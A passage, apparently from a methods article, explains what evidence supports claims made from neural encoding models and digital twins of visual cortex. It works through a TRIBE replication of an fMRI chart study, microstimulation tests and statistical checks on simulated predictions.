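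Bars and chirps don't grow the way an approaching object does, so good predictions for them don't guarantee good predictions for it. The researchers describe the looming result as a hypothesis they have not tested in animals. They note that it resembles findings in locusts, which makes it more plausible but doesn't replace a recording in mice. The simulation is already useful for choosing which few of about 50 response types to record from next.

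### When the simulation repeats a published experiment

A simulation that reproduces a known result adds no new brain measurements, even though it can look like a replication. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) are careful about this distinction in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* They ran the second version of TRIBE on the images from an earlier fMRI experiment, in which 20 people read bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts. The original researchers had reported 14 places on the cortex where one kind of chart evoked a stronger response than the other. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference in 11 of them.

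Random guessing would get 11 or more of the 14 results right about 3% of the time if the results were independent. Several come from neighbouring or matching regions, so they aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that. Some of the correct predictions also rest on tiny predicted differences, particularly in the frontal lobes. The people in the scanner were answering questions about the charts, while the model received only a silent three-second video of each chart, so it had no information about the task.

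Nasirzadeh Orang and While treat the agreement between the model and the human results as evidence about the model, and say that it doesn't independently confirm those results. If the model had disagreed everywhere, nobody would have rejected the original experiment, so agreement is at most weak evidence for the experiment's findings.

### Matching a claim to a test

The table gives the least evidence that would support some common uses of a digital twin.

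| Claim from the model | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
| A neuron prefers a certain orientation | Measured and simulated preferences compared in similar neurons, with the error for that strength of tuning |
| A new kind of stimulus evokes a certain response | Recorded responses to that kind of stimulus, in at least some animals |
| An image excites or suppresses a neuron more than any other | The image shown to the same neuron, alongside the best rival images |
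| A neuron ignores certain changes to an image | The changed images shown to the same neuron, alongside equally large changes of other kinds |
| One model describes the neurons better than another | Recorded responses to images on which the two disagree |
| Activity at one site influences what the animal does | Stimulating or silencing that site |

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers used a model to choose both the images to show and the sites to stimulate in higher visual cortex, then stimulated those sites in living animals. The model's predictions were associated with the shifts in the animals' responses. Fitting a model only to recordings could not have established this, because such a model learns which activity accompanies a stimulus but not what that activity causes.

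The size of the simulated effect matters as well as its kind. If errors in preferred orientation are roughly normal with a median size of 7°, their standard deviation is about 10°. A simulated difference of 3° between two neurons is then meaningless, but the same difference between the averages of two groups of 1,000 neurons would be about six standard errors if the errors are independent. Errors from a shared core are not independent and don't average out, so a researcher comparing groups should first check, on recorded responses, that the model is equally accurate for both groups.

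When a simulation produces hundreds of predictions, a researcher can estimate how many are right by testing a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen predictions all prove correct in the animal, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rest are wrong. The sample has to be random because the predictions that look most convincing are likely to be the ones the model gets right.

If the neurons no longer exist, as in MICrONS, the best option is to repeat the whole chain of models in living animals, as Ding and colleagues did, and report how well the final quantity agrees with a direct measurement. They found a correlation of 0.46 between the two, which is more relevant to the claim about wiring than any of the scores for predicting responses.
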